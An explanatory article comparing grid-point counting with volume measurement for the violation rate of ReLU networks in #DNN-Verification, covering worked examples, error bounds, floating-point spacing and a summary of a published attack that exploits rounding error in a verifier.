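# Grid points or volume: two ways to measure how many inputs make a neural network break a rule

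## What is being counted when a network breaks a rule?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove what a trained neural network will or won't do. The standard question is whether any input within some range makes the network break a given rule. A newer question is how many such inputs there are. Most networks take real numbers as inputs, and any range of real numbers contains infinitely many of them, so researchers must define "how many" before they can compute it. They have done this in two ways, either by counting the points on an evenly spaced grid of inputs where the rule fails, or by measuring the length, area or volume of the region where it fails.

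### Networks, properties and verifiers

Much of this work concerns ReLU networks, which pass a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then, except in the last layer, replaces every negative result with zero. This function, max(0, t), is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), which posed the counting question for general deep neural networks (DNNs), uses a small example with two inputs and one output. On the input (1, 0), the first weighted sums are 5 and −1. The ReLU step keeps the 5 and replaces the −1 with 0, and a final weighted sum gives an output of −5.

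If the input moves slightly, the first hidden unit stays positive, the second stays at zero, and the output changes linearly. The slope changes only where a hidden unit switches on or off. So a ReLU network is continuous, and its input space divides into finitely many pieces, called linear regions, and the network is a single linear function on each.

A property states the rule in a checkable form. It consists of an input region and a condition on the output that marks a violation. In the toy example, the region is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network should output at least 0, so an output below 0 is a violation, and (1, 0) is a violating input. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) gives a more practical example, a robot that steers by laser distance readings on a scale from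 0 (closest) to 1. The region contains the inputs whose frontal readings lie between 0.01 and 0.05, which means an obstacle is right ahead. The violation is choosing to drive forward.

A decision verifier takes a network and a property and returns either SAT or UNSAT. SAT (for "satisfiable") means that at least one input in the region violates the property, and the tool normally supplies one as a counterexample, but the answer doesn't show how many others there are. UNSAT means that no input in the region violates the property, so there is nothing to count. Testing could not establish this, because it cannot cover infinitely many inputs.

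ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a standard test case in the field. It consists of 45 ReLU networks with five inputs each. Under one of its rules, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own. Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule. A decision verifier returns SAT for all 34, so an engineer can't tell from its output which are worst. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli measured three of them and found that they broke the rule on 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.2% of the input region. The largest share is about fifteen times the smallest.

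The spread can be far wider than that. The same paper reports a violation rate of 27.98% for one robot controller and 0.00012% for a small test network with three inputs. The two networks were checked against different properties, but the verdict is SAT for both, even though the first rate is more than 200,000 times the second.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, add a statistical reason for measuring how many inputs break a rule. Training is a random process, and designers usually promise that a network behaves well with high probability, not always. One bad input is therefore no surprise, so it matters whether there are enough of them to contradict the promise. Knowing how many there are would also let engineers choose among candidate networks or steer training toward fewer violations.

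### The 2023 definition, and why it fails on real inputs

Write X for the input region and Γ for the set of all violating inputs in it. Marzari and colleagues define #DNN-Verification as the problem of computing |Γ|, the cardinality of Γ, which is the number of elements it has. (The "#" is the usual prefix for counting problems, and the authors prove that this one belongs among the hard ones.) For the uses they have in mind they prefer a ratio, the violation rate:

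VR = |Γ| / |X|

The count and rate of violations are both straightforward when the input set X is finite. If X contains 1,000 inputs and 30 of them violate the property, the count is 30 and the rate is 3%.

With real-valued inputs, neither the count |Γ| nor the violation rate is useful. The toy network's output at (1, 0) is −5, and the network is continuous, so every input close enough to (1, 0) also produces an output below zero. Those inputs fill a small patch of the square, and even a tiny patch contains infinitely many points. It contains as many points as the whole square, in the sense that the two sets of points can be paired one to one. For example, stretching a small square onto a larger one pairs each point of the first with exactly one point of the second. A network that fails on a tiny part of its input region therefore has the same |Γ| as one that fails nearly everywhere, and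 the violation rate becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

|Γ| can be finite. If no input violates the property, it is 0, which agrees with the UNSAT verdict. It can also be finite and positive when only isolated points meet the violation condition, for example when a violation means an output of 10 or more and the network peaks at exactly 10 at a single input. But with a strict condition such as "output below 0", over an ordinary box of inputs, if one input violates the property, infinitely many others do too. The cardinality is then either zero or infinite, so it gives the same information as a decision verifier.

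### Two repairs

The first repair is to make the set of inputs finite. Choose a grid spacing h, and let G(h) be the set of points whose coordinates are all whole multiples of h. The grid count is the number of violating points in G(h), and the rate is

VR(h) = |Γ ∩ G(h)| / |X ∩ G(h)|

where the symbol ∩ restricts each set to the points it shares with the grid. Marzari and colleagues do this for their toy network with two decimal digits per input, so h = 0.01. Each input can then take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, and the square holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points. Of these, 8,951 give an output below zero and the other 1,250 comply with the rule. The violation rate is 8,951 / 10,201, or 87.7%.

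The count of 8,951 depends on both the network and the grid. With three decimal digits, the same square would hold 1,002,001 points, and the count would change. The number of points also grows with the number of inputs. Five inputs with two decimal digits each, over the same range, make about 10.5 billion points.

The second repair keeps the real numbers and replaces counting with measuring:

VR = Vol(Γ) / Vol(X)

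Here Vol is the d-dimensional volume, where d is the number of inputs. It is length for one input, area for two, and volume for three. The formula does not include the grid spacing. In the toy example, Vol(X) is the area of the unit square, which is 1, so the rate is the area of the violating region.

For a ReLU network and a condition such as "output below 0", this volume always exists. The network has finitely many linear regions, and the condition cuts each one along a flat boundary and keeps the part on one side. The violating set is therefore a finite union of flat-sided pieces (polytopes), each with a definite volume. However, any part of the violating set with lower dimension than the input space adds nothing to the volume. In the square, for example, a single violating point or line segment has zero area. For the network that peaks at exactly 10, a decision verifier would return SAT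 while the volume would be 0.

Each ratio is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random, from the grid or from the whole region, violates the property. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, warn that such a rate is not the true probability of a violation while a robot performs its task, because it weights all situations equally even though some come up much more often than others.

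### How the definition moved

The earlier counting work did not have to choose between grid points and volume. Baluta and colleagues studied binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose hidden units output one of two values. They encoded each network and its property as a formula over bits. An input of n bits has exactly 2ⁿ possible values, so the violating inputs form a finite set, and dividing their number by 2ⁿ gives a probability. Counting them was difficult because the inputs ran to hundreds of bits. Converting an ordinary network to a binarized one does not help in general, because the conversion can change which inputs violate the property. Marzari and colleagues give this as a reason for defining the problem directly on ordinary networks.

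Their group, at the University of Verona, had first measured violations by size. In 2020 Corsi and colleagues noted that the input space is infinite and introduced the violation rate, the percentage of the input area that causes a violation. Their method cuts the region into smaller and smaller boxes, adds up the sizes of the boxes where the rule fails, and divides by the size of the whole region.

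The 2023 definition replaced area with cardinality, the number of points. Marzari and colleagues then assume "without loss of generality" that the input space is discrete. They argue that the grid can be as fine as the machine's decimal digits allow, so nothing is lost in practice. They add that their methods do not depend on this assumption, and that no grid would be needed if the underlying verifier could handle continuous values. Whether the assumption is harmless depends on the effects of grid spacing and computer arithmetic, discussed below.

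The group's next paper on the subject, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023; published in the 2024 AAAI proceedings), instead treats cardinality as "a proxy for the volume". Its inputs are continuous, so any non-empty set of the kind it considers has infinitely many points. The paper also allows the set to be read as grid points, on the grounds that it becomes finite again at machine precision.

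Two papers from the following months also move toward measuring volume. In December 2023 Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli described #DNN-Verification as computing the size of the unsafe regions. Their exact method adds up the volumes of the boxes in which every point violates the property, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a continuous input space could hold infinitely many violations. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) keep |Γ|, the number of violating points, as the formal output, but tell the reader to view it as a portion of the input space.

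By late 2025, the formulas themselves used volume. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) look for a modest number of boxes that together approximate the set of inputs producing a given output. They grade a solution by two ratios of volumes: coverage, the share of the true set that lies inside the boxes, and error, the share of the boxes that lies outside the true set. They still draw on the older idea when they defend their method's limited resolution, remarking that the input space can be treated as discrete down to machine precision.

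In May 2026, Marzari and Marchesini made volume part of the definition of a counting problem in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study networks with a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising what the network has received so far. They fix the current observation and consider the hidden states instead of the inputs. Γ becomes the set of feasible hidden states, those that could arise from some past, on which the network picks a bad action, and the output of the problem is Vol(Γ). They interpret this volume, relative to the volume of the hidden-state space, as the probability of undesired behaviour. They also describe the 2023 problem as computing the volume of the inputs that violate a behaviour.

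Their experiments also show that a violation rate depends heavily on which states it covers. For a small navigation task on a 4 × 4 map, the average rate was 23.87% when they sampled hidden states uniformly, feasible or not. When they sampled only states that a trained classifier judged feasible, the rate was 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from an exact calculation.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the most recent statement of the problem in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, from July 2026. In their version, the output is the whole unsafe region Γ, for example as a union of polytopes "whose volume can be estimated". They suggest using Γ to judge how serious the remaining risk is, by measuring either its size or its probability mass, which can give more weight to the situations a system meets more often.

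## How does the answer change with the spacing of the grid?

For a ReLU network, the violation rate on a grid approaches the rate by volume as the spacing h shrinks towards zero, but not steadily. A finer grid can give a worse estimate than a coarser one, and a grid of ten thousand points can contain no violating input while violations fill 0.8% of the region. Both effects appear even in networks with two inputs and two hidden units.

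### A strip along the diagonal

Take the network with output

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 0.005

At most one of the two hidden units is positive at a time, and their sum is |x₁ − x₂|. The inputs range over the unit square, and a negative output is a violation. The violating region is a strip along the diagonal where the inputs differ by less than 0.005. The rest of the square is two right triangles with legs of length 0.995 and a total area of 0.995² = 0.990025, so the strip has an area of 0.009975, or 0.9975% of the square.

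On a grid, the difference x₁ − x₂ is a whole multiple of h. The grid points therefore lie in rows parallel to the strip, and the count depends on how many rows fall inside it. With h = 0.1, only the diagonal row falls inside, so 11 of the 121 points violate the rule. The table shows the results for finer grids.

| Spacing h | Grid points | Points with f < 0 | Violation rate | Rate if f = 0 also counts |
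|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 11 | 9.09% | 9.09% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 101 | 0.990% | 0.990% |
| 0.005 | 40,401 | 201 | 0.498% | 1.488% |
| 0.001 | 1,002,001 | 8,989 | 0.897% | 1.096% |
| 0.0001 | 100,020,001 | 987,649 | 0.987% | 1.007% |

A spacing of 0.01 gives the estimate closest to the true area, with an error of 0.007 percentage points. A spacing of 0.0001 uses nearly ten thousand times as many points, but its error is 0.010 percentage points. A spacing of 0.005 gives a larger error than either, with an estimate half the true value.

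The good result at 0.01 is a coincidence. Each row of grid points represents a band of the square in which x₁ − x₂ varies by h. At h = 0.01, the one row inside the strip represents a band of width 0.01, the same width as the strip. At h = 0.005, still only one row is inside, because the next row on either side lies exactly on the strip's edge, where the output is 0, not negative. Its band has width 0.005 and covers half the strip. At h = 0.001, nine rows fit, with a combined width of 0.009, and at h = 0.0001, 99 rows fit, with a combined width of 0.0099.

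The rows on the edges also explain the last column. If the rule treats an output of exactly 0 as a violation, the count at h = 0.001 rises by 1,992 points and the rate goes from 0.897% to 1.096%. The area stays at 0.9975%, since lines have no area. An engineer will rarely care whether a rule reads "below 0" or "at most 0", yet about a fifth of the grid count depends on it here. (These figures assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can push an edge point to either side, and the floating-point numbers that computers use are not evenly spaced in the first place.)

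### An empty grid and a line full of violations

If the strip is moved slightly off the diagonal, an input violates the property when |x₁ − x₂ − 0.005| < 0.004. A ReLU network can compute this just as easily by adding a constant inside each hidden unit. The violating inputs have x₁ − x₂ between 0.001 and 0.009 and cover (0.999² − 0.991²) / 2 = 0.796% of the square.

On the grids with spacing h = 0.1 and h = 0.01, no multiple of h lies between 0.001 and 0.009, so the grid count is zero. A decision verifier that works over the real numbers would return SAT for the same network. Anyone who took the zero for UNSAT would approve a network that fails on about one input in 126. The violation rate on the grid is 0.696% at h = 0.001 and 0.786% at h = 0.0001.

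A grid can't miss a region that is thick enough in every direction. Chandrasekaran and Vempala, in *Integer Feasibility of Random Polytopes*, note that any polytope in d dimensions that contains a ball of radius √d/2 also contains a point with whole-number coordinates. Rounding each coordinate of the ball's centre to the nearest whole number changes it by at most 1/2, so the rounded point is within √d/2 of the centre and therefore inside the ball. On a grid of spacing h, the required radius is h√d/2. The largest disc that fits in the shifted strip has a radius of about 0.0028, so every grid with a spacing below 0.004 must contain violating points. The guarantee doesn't cover a spacing of 0.01, which would require a radius of about 0.0071.

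The required radius grows with the number of inputs, and with 100 inputs it is five grid steps. Chandrasekaran and Vempala show that a smaller ball is usually enough if the sides of the polytope point in random directions. When the number of sides is a large enough fixed multiple of the number of inputs, a polytope that contains a ball of constant radius very likely contains a whole-number point. The sides of a violating region need not point in random directions, and those of the strip don't.

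The opposite error is also possible. Suppose we remove the −0.005 from the original network, so that its output is |x₁ − x₂|, and call an output of 0 or less a violation. The inputs that violate the property then form the line x₁ = x₂, which has zero area. But every grid has points on this line, with 11 at h = 0.1, 101 at h = 0.01 and 1,001 at h = 0.001.

At the two coarser spacings, these are the same points that violated the original property. The grid counts are therefore identical for a network that fails on almost 1% of the square and for one that fails on none of its area. At h = 0.01, the violation rate is 0% for the network with the shifted strip and 0.990% for the network with the line, so someone choosing by grid count would pick the network that fails on the larger area.

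Counting at two fine spacings helps to tell these cases apart. When h shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0001, the number of violating points on the line grows about tenfold, from 1,001 to 10,001, and the line's violation rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The number in the original strip grows by a factor of about 110, and the strip's rate hardly changes.

### A bound on the error

To see how far apart the two rates can be in general, suppose the input region is the unit cube in d dimensions. It is divided into cubic cells of side h, with N = 1/h cells along each input and one grid point at the centre of each cell. There are Nᵈ cells, each with volume hᵈ, so each violating grid point adds the volume of its cell to the violation rate.

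The comparison can then go cell by cell. If every input in a cell violates the property, the cell adds hᵈ to both the grid rate and the volume. If no input in it does, the cell adds nothing to either. The two can disagree only on a mixed cell, one that contains both kinds of input, and there by at most hᵈ. If K is the number of mixed cells,

|VR(h) − Vol(Γ)| ≤ K · hᵈ

Since the network is continuous, a mixed cell must contain a point of the boundary of Γ, where the output equals the threshold. Inside one linear region, the points where the output equals the threshold lie on a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). If the output is constant on a region, any boundary points there lie on a neighbouring region's hyperplane. So if the network has R linear regions, the boundary lies on at most R hyperplanes.

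It remains to count the cells that one hyperplane can pass through. Arrange the cells in diagonal chains, where each step of a chain moves one cell along every input at once. For each input, choose the direction of the step, up or down, so that the linear function defining the hyperplane never decreases along the way. Its values inside one cell of a chain are then all lower than its values inside the next, so it can reach the threshold inside at most one cell per chain. Every chain starts at one of d faces of the cube, and each face has Nᵈ⁻¹ cells, which makes at most d · Nᵈ⁻¹ chains. One hyperplane therefore cuts at most d/hᵈ⁻¹ cells, and R hyperplanes cut at most R · d/hᵈ⁻¹. Multiplying by the volume of a cell gives

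|VR(h) − Vol(Γ)| ≤ R · d · h

The diagonal strip comes from a network with two linear regions and two inputs, so the bound is 4h. At h = 0.01 the bound is 4 percentage points, which is four times the area of the strip and therefore almost uninformative. At h = 0.001 it is 0.4 points, and the actual error is about 0.1. The bound falls in proportion to h, while the actual error varies irregularly below it.

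The grids in the table include points on the edges of the square, so they are not quite cell-centred. Such a grid is the cell-centred grid of a box that extends h/2 further on every side. This adds an error of at most d · h, with R now counted over the larger box.

The extra error can be noticeable when a grid is coarse. *Approximating Integer Solution Counting via Space Quantification for Linear Constraints* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three numbers between 1 and 32 must be able to form the sides of a triangle. There are 16,400 whole-number solutions, and the region of real solutions has a volume of 16,291, which is less than 1% smaller. But the rates are further apart, at 50.0% and 54.7%, because the surrounding box contains 32³ = 32,768 whole-number points and has a volume of only 31³ = 29,791.

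### Why the bound is weak for real networks

R · d · h is hard to use as a guarantee because R, the number of linear regions, could be very large. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, in six layers of 50. Each unit can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If each pattern had its own linear region, guaranteeing accuracy to within one percentage point would require a spacing of about 10⁻⁹³.

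Most of those patterns can't occur with only five inputs. Fifty hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, and each of the six layers can divide every existing piece that way again. This lowers the limit to about 2 × 10³⁸ regions and raises the required spacing to about 10⁻⁴¹, which is still useless in practice. The property also compares one output score with four others, so a single region can contribute up to four hyperplanes. (Proofs about computational difficulty can use the bound all the same, because even 10⁻⁹³ takes only about 310 binary digits to write down.)

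The bound is loose because it treats each region's hyperplane as if it ran across the whole cube, when only the part inside that region can belong to the boundary. The error depends on how much boundary there is. For a single convex body, Betke and Böröczky's *Asymptotic Formulae for the Lattice Point Enumerator* shows that the number of grid points differs from the volume by at most half of a grid-adapted surface area, plus terms that are negligible on fine grids. As a rate, the error is at most about S · h/2, where S is that surface area. The paper also shows that the main term can't be improved for any convex body.

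The error shrinks faster than h for bodies with rounded boundaries. But the violating regions of ReLU networks have flat sides, which can line up with entire rows of grid points, as the edges of the strip do. Counting grid points then adds or removes half a band at each edge, which shifts the rate by about h in total. This shift is 0.1 percentage points at h = 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points at h = 0.0001, which agrees with the table.

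Ge, Ma and colleagues prove a related result for convex polytopes. They use the same cell argument, with grid points at the corners of the cells. They count the cells needed to cover one face of the surrounding box in each direction, and show that the number of boundary cells is at most about twice the sum of these counts. In the unit cube this gives an error of roughly 2 · d · h for one convex polytope, however many sides it has. So the error is small for a violating region that forms a few large convex pieces, even if it spans millions of linear regions. The bound is poor again when the region is scattered over many separate pieces, and nobody can tell from the size of the network alone which case applies.

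This formula can overshoot badly even for one polytope. Ge and Biere (2024), in *Improved Bounds of Integer Solution Counts via Volume*, replace it with an estimate of the number of boundary cells. They draw random points from all the cells that touch the polytope and record the share that fall in boundary cells. The resulting bounds were usually much tighter in their experiments, but they are guaranteed only with a chosen probability.

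### When do grid points and volume agree?

Mathematicians and computer scientists compared the two quantities for single polytopes well before anyone applied them to neural networks. The best-known condition comes from *Sampling Lattice Points* (Kannan and Vempala, 1997), as reported in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020). If a polytope with m sides contains a ball of radius d√(log m), measured in grid steps, then its volume equals the number of grid points inside it to within a constant factor.

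A rough argument explains the formula. Each grid point in the polytope sits at the centre of a cell. Some cells stick out past the polytope's sides, so their total volume can exceed that of the polytope. A cell's corner can stick out by as much as √d/2, but most of the cell's volume lies much closer to its centre in any given direction. Even with all m sides considered together, at least half of each cell stays within about √(log m) of the polytope. Pushing every side outwards by that distance therefore gives an enlarged polytope that contains at least half of every cell. If the original polytope contains a ball of radius r, the push enlarges it by a factor of at most 1 + √(log m)/r in each direction, and so multiplies its volume by at most that factor to the power d. This volume increase stays below a fixed constant factor if r is at least d√(log m). A similar argument with a shrunken polytope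 gives the other direction.

The original strip has six sides, counting the short ones at its ends, and the largest disc inside it has a radius of about 0.0035. With natural logarithms, the strip meets the condition when h is below about 0.0013. The grid with h = 0.001 therefore meets it, and its rate is 90% of the true one. At h = 0.01 the strip fails the condition, even though the two rates agree to within 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it guarantees only that the grid's rate has the right order of magnitude.

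The condition is also hard to meet for a real network. A piece of an ACAS Xu violating region could have up to 314 sides, with one for each of the 300 hidden units, ten for the input box and four for the comparisons between scores. A piece with that many sides would have to contain a ball with a radius of 12 grid steps. The condition applies to each convex polytope separately, so the thin slivers in a violating region can fail it even if the large pieces pass.

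In practice, the volume is often closer to the count than the theory guarantees. Ge, Ma and colleagues compared the two for constraints from packing problems, scheduling and the analysis of computer programs, and found that the volume was generally within 10% of the count. They also point out that one can compute a volume from counts to any precision by refining the grid, but cannot use the volume to compute the count on a fixed grid to any precision. Their example is similar to the shifted strip, but parallel to an axis: a long rectangle less than one grid step wide can have any area and still contain no grid point.

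The same boundary effect complicates random sampling. Ge (2023), in *Approximate Integer Solution Counts over Linear Arithmetic Constraints*, observes that drawing real points uniformly from a polytope and rounding each to the nearest grid point produces the grid points near its sides too rarely, because parts of their cells lie outside. Ge's method enlarges the polytope until it contains all of those cells, then discards every draw that rounds to a point outside the original. The share of draws kept is the number of grid points in the original polytope divided by the enlarged volume. That share can be tiny for a thin polytope with few grid points, so the method is slowest when count and volume disagree most.

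### One, three and five decimal digits on ACAS Xu

Marzari and colleagues tested how grid spacing affects results on a real benchmark, the ACAS Xu rule about distant, slow intruders. Their randomised algorithm, CountingProVe, returns an interval for the violation rate with at least 99% confidence. With inputs rounded to one decimal digit, the intervals averaged 64.8 percentage points wide, and a run took about 213 minutes. Three digits gave an average width of 2.83 points in about 242 minutes, and five digits gave 2.2 points in about 315 minutes. The researchers concluded that a coarser grid is faster but less accurate, and chose three digits for their main experiments.

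The width of an interval measures how precisely the algorithm determined the rate, not how close that rate is to the true volume. For example, an exact count of the strip at h = 0.1 would give an interval of zero width at 9.09%, which is nine times the true area. The test had no independent value to compare the intervals with, because the exact counter had not finished after 24 hours on any of the ACAS Xu networks.

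The wide intervals at one digit probably come more from the algorithm than from the grid. If five inputs each range from 0 to 1, a one-digit grid has only 11⁵ = 161,051 points. A laptop could run a network of this size on all of them within seconds and obtain the exact grid rate. CountingProVe instead repeatedly cuts the region in two, keeps one side at random and doubles its estimate to account for the other. This works well only if both sides contain about the same number of violations, and an even split is often impossible when the cuts can fall only on one-digit values.

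The test does give useful evidence about running time. Going from one digit to five multiplies the number of points in a five-input unit cube by more than 10¹⁹, but the running time rose by less than half. A method that handles whole boxes of inputs at a time needs little extra time for a finer grid. The last two digits reduced the width by only about 0.6 points and took 73 more minutes.

### The figure of 23,547 violating points

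Raw counts are easy to get wrong, and the same paper contains an example. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe found a violation rate of at least 2.35%. Marzari and colleagues convert this to at least 23,547 violating points on a grid with three decimal digits.

With three decimal places, an input between 0 and 1 has 1,001 possible values, and 2.35% of 1,001² is 23,547. That is the count for a network with two inputs, like the toy example earlier in the paper, but ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. If all five covered a range of length 1, the grid would have 1,001⁵ points, or about 10¹⁵, and 2.35% of them would be about 23.6 trillion, so the published figure would be too low by a factor of about a billion.

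The correct number also depends on the range of each input. An input that covers a range of length w contributes w/h + 1 values. A rule about distant, slow intruders leaves out much of the input space. If it restricted three of the five inputs to a twentieth of their range, for example, the grid would have 1,001² × 51³ points, or about 133 billion, and 2.35% of them would be about 3.1 billion.

The slip does not affect the paper's results, because the algorithm computes the rate directly and the authors derived the count from it afterwards. It shows why a raw count means little without the spacing, the number of inputs and their ranges. The rate divides out all three, so it can be compared across grids once the spacing is small relative to the thinnest relevant part of the violating region.

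## What if the grid is the set of floating-point numbers?

Marzari and colleagues justified a discrete input space by noting that a grid can be as fine as the machine's precision allows. Taken literally, this makes the grid the set of numbers a computer can store, so nobody has to choose a spacing. But most neural networks run on floating-point numbers, which lie far closer together near zero than near 1. A count over them can therefore be far from the volume, however small the gaps are, and it changes when an engineer rescales an input. Separately, rounding inside the network can make the same input violate a rule on one machine and comply with it on another.

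### How floating-point numbers are spaced

Machine-learning libraries typically use the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. One bit stores the sign, eight bits store an exponent E between 0 and 255, and 23 bits store a fraction F, which is a whole number from 0 to 8,388,607. For E between 1 and 254, a positive number has the value

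(1 + F / 2²³) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷

If E is fixed, varying F gives 8,388,608 evenly spaced numbers, from 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ to just below twice that. Raising E by one doubles the range they cover but not how many there are, so the gaps between them double. The gap is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, between 0.5 and 1. It is half as large between 0.25 and 0.5, and twice as large between 1 and 2. Large and small numbers therefore have about the same relative precision, roughly seven significant digits, which suits calculation but makes the grid very uneven.

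Exponent 0 is for zero and the "subnormal" numbers, which are evenly spaced below 2⁻¹²⁶. Exponent 255 is for infinities and error values.

The number 1 has E = 127 and F = 0. The 127 blocks with exponents 0 to 126 lie below it, and each contains 8,388,608 numbers. Including 1, there are 1,065,353,217 floating-point numbers from 0 to 1, counting zero once although the format also has a negative zero. Only one block, or 0.79% of the total, covers the stretch from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Sixty-four blocks, just over half, lie below 2⁻⁶³, or about 10⁻¹⁹.

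### A violation rate of 50% or 0.79%

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and violates its property exactly when x is at least 0.5. Its violation rate is 50% by volume but 0.79% by float count, which is the share of 32-bit floating-point numbers in the region that violate the property. A second network that fails only below 2⁻⁶³ has a rate of 50.4% by float count, although its violating region has a length of about 10⁻¹⁹. An engineer who compared the two by float count would choose the first, which fails on half of the range.

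The relative difference grows with the number of inputs. If a network has five inputs and fails when all of them are at least 0.5, the failure rate is 3.1% by volume and about three in 100 billion by counting floats.

For the diagonal strip from the previous section, counting floats instead gives a much higher failure rate than measuring area. The network fails when two inputs differ by less than 0.005, which happens on 0.9975% of the square. But 93.9% of the 32-bit floats from 0 to 1 are below 0.005, and any two of those differ by less than 0.005, so at least 88% of all pairs of floats violate the property. The shifted strip, which covers 0.796% of the square, excludes the corner near zero where floats are densest, and its failure rate by float count is only about 2%.

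A more precise format doesn't fix this. The 64-bit format has 11 exponent bits and therefore 1,023 blocks below 1, so the numbers from 0.5 to 1 make up 0.098% of the total instead of 0.79%. Extra fraction bits would leave the share almost unchanged, because they add equally many numbers to every block. On an evenly spaced grid, the rate approaches the volume as the spacing shrinks. On floating-point numbers, it instead approaches the probability of a violation when someone picks a random bit pattern from the range. Few real inputs arise that way, since half of the numbers picked would be smaller than 10⁻¹⁸.

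We can correct the count by weighting each float by the length of the interval that rounds to it. The 8 million floats in the upper half then have a combined weight of one half, and the rate returns to 50%. But this weighted sum is an estimate of the volume rather than a count of grid points.

### Rescaling an input changes the count

Engineers routinely rescale inputs before training, for example to range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the violation rate by volume, but it moves the dense part of the floating-point grid elsewhere in the input region. The table shows three networks, each with one input. In the last two columns, the network's input is 2x − 1 or x + 1 instead of x, and the count covers every 32-bit number in the new range.

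| Inputs that violate the property | By volume | Floats from 0 to 1 | Floats from −1 to 1 | Floats from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 0.79% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| x from 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% | 1.18% | 99.2% | 50.0% |
| x from 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 97.3% | 0.16% | 10.0% |

The last column agrees with the volume because all numbers from 1 up to 2 belong to a single block of evenly spaced floats. In the other columns, the rate depends mostly on whether the violating inputs include zero. The networks in each row make the same decisions about the same situations, so their rates differ only because of the choice of scale. Stretching a range that starts at zero changes the rate less than shifting it. If x ran from 0 to 1,024, the upper half would still contain 0.73% of the floats.

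An evenly spaced grid doesn't have this problem. With three decimal digits, 501 of the 1,001 points from 0 to 1 are at least 0.5. If the scale changes to −1 to 1 and the spacing to 0.002, the same 501 points remain. Fixed-point numbers, which many small devices use, behave the same way. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines them as the whole-number multiples of 2⁻ᶠ within some range, where f is the number of bits after the point. They form a grid with h = 2⁻ᶠ, so the error bound for even grids applies. Marzari and colleagues' assumption is therefore reasonable if "machine precision" means a fixed-point format or a fixed number of decimal places, but it fails if the phrase means the floating-point numbers themselves.

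Even the set of distinct floats depends on the software. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the TensorFlow library and found that at 32 bits it treats subnormal numbers as zero. There are 8,388,607 positive subnormals, nearly as many as there are floats from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a network outputs its input unchanged, and the property requires the output to be greater than 0. Of the floats from 0 to 1, only 0 violates the property under the standard, but 8,388,608 do under TensorFlow.

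In many systems, the data source already supplies a better grid. A pixel in an ordinary digital image has one of 256 brightness levels, which a network usually receives as k/255 for a whole number k. The levels are evenly spaced apart from tiny rounding errors, and 128 of them are above 0.5. The other billion floats between 0 and 1 never occur. Some data has no such grid, such as the 28 continuous measurements in HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset that Murray also tested.

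### What the network computes on those inputs

So far we have treated the inputs as floating-point numbers but assumed that the network computes exactly. A deployed network also rounds the result of every addition and multiplication. This rounding can change whether an input violates the property, even if the grid stays the same.

A wider version of the diagonal strip shows how. The network now fails when its two inputs differ by less than 0.1, and it runs in 64-bit arithmetic. In exact decimal arithmetic, the inputs (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3) all lie on the edge of the strip, so the output should be 0 each time. The computer gets exactly 0 for the first pair, slightly less than 0 for the second and slightly more than 0 for the third, so only (0.3, 0.2) counts as a violation.

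In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to attack a decision verifier called MIPVerify. They studied robustness, the property that small changes to an image never change its classification. They first dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, so that a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image that came closest to a wrong classification. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image and kept those that moved the score toward a wrong classification. If the real software then misclassified an image within the permitted range, the certificate was false.

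They tried this on 32 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 32 small photographs from CIFAR-10, with five implementations of the same type of network layer. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 with ordinary matrix multiplication on the same graphics card. The weights and starting images were the same, so the sets of violating inputs differed between implementations.

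Jia and Rinard also changed a single pixel by less than a millionth and found that the output fluctuated irregularly, although no hidden unit switched on or off. In the real-number model, the output would have changed linearly. In the deployed network, the flat boundary of the violating region therefore becomes a thin band in which violating and compliant floats can be mixed. An exact float count would have to determine whether each float in that band violates the rule.

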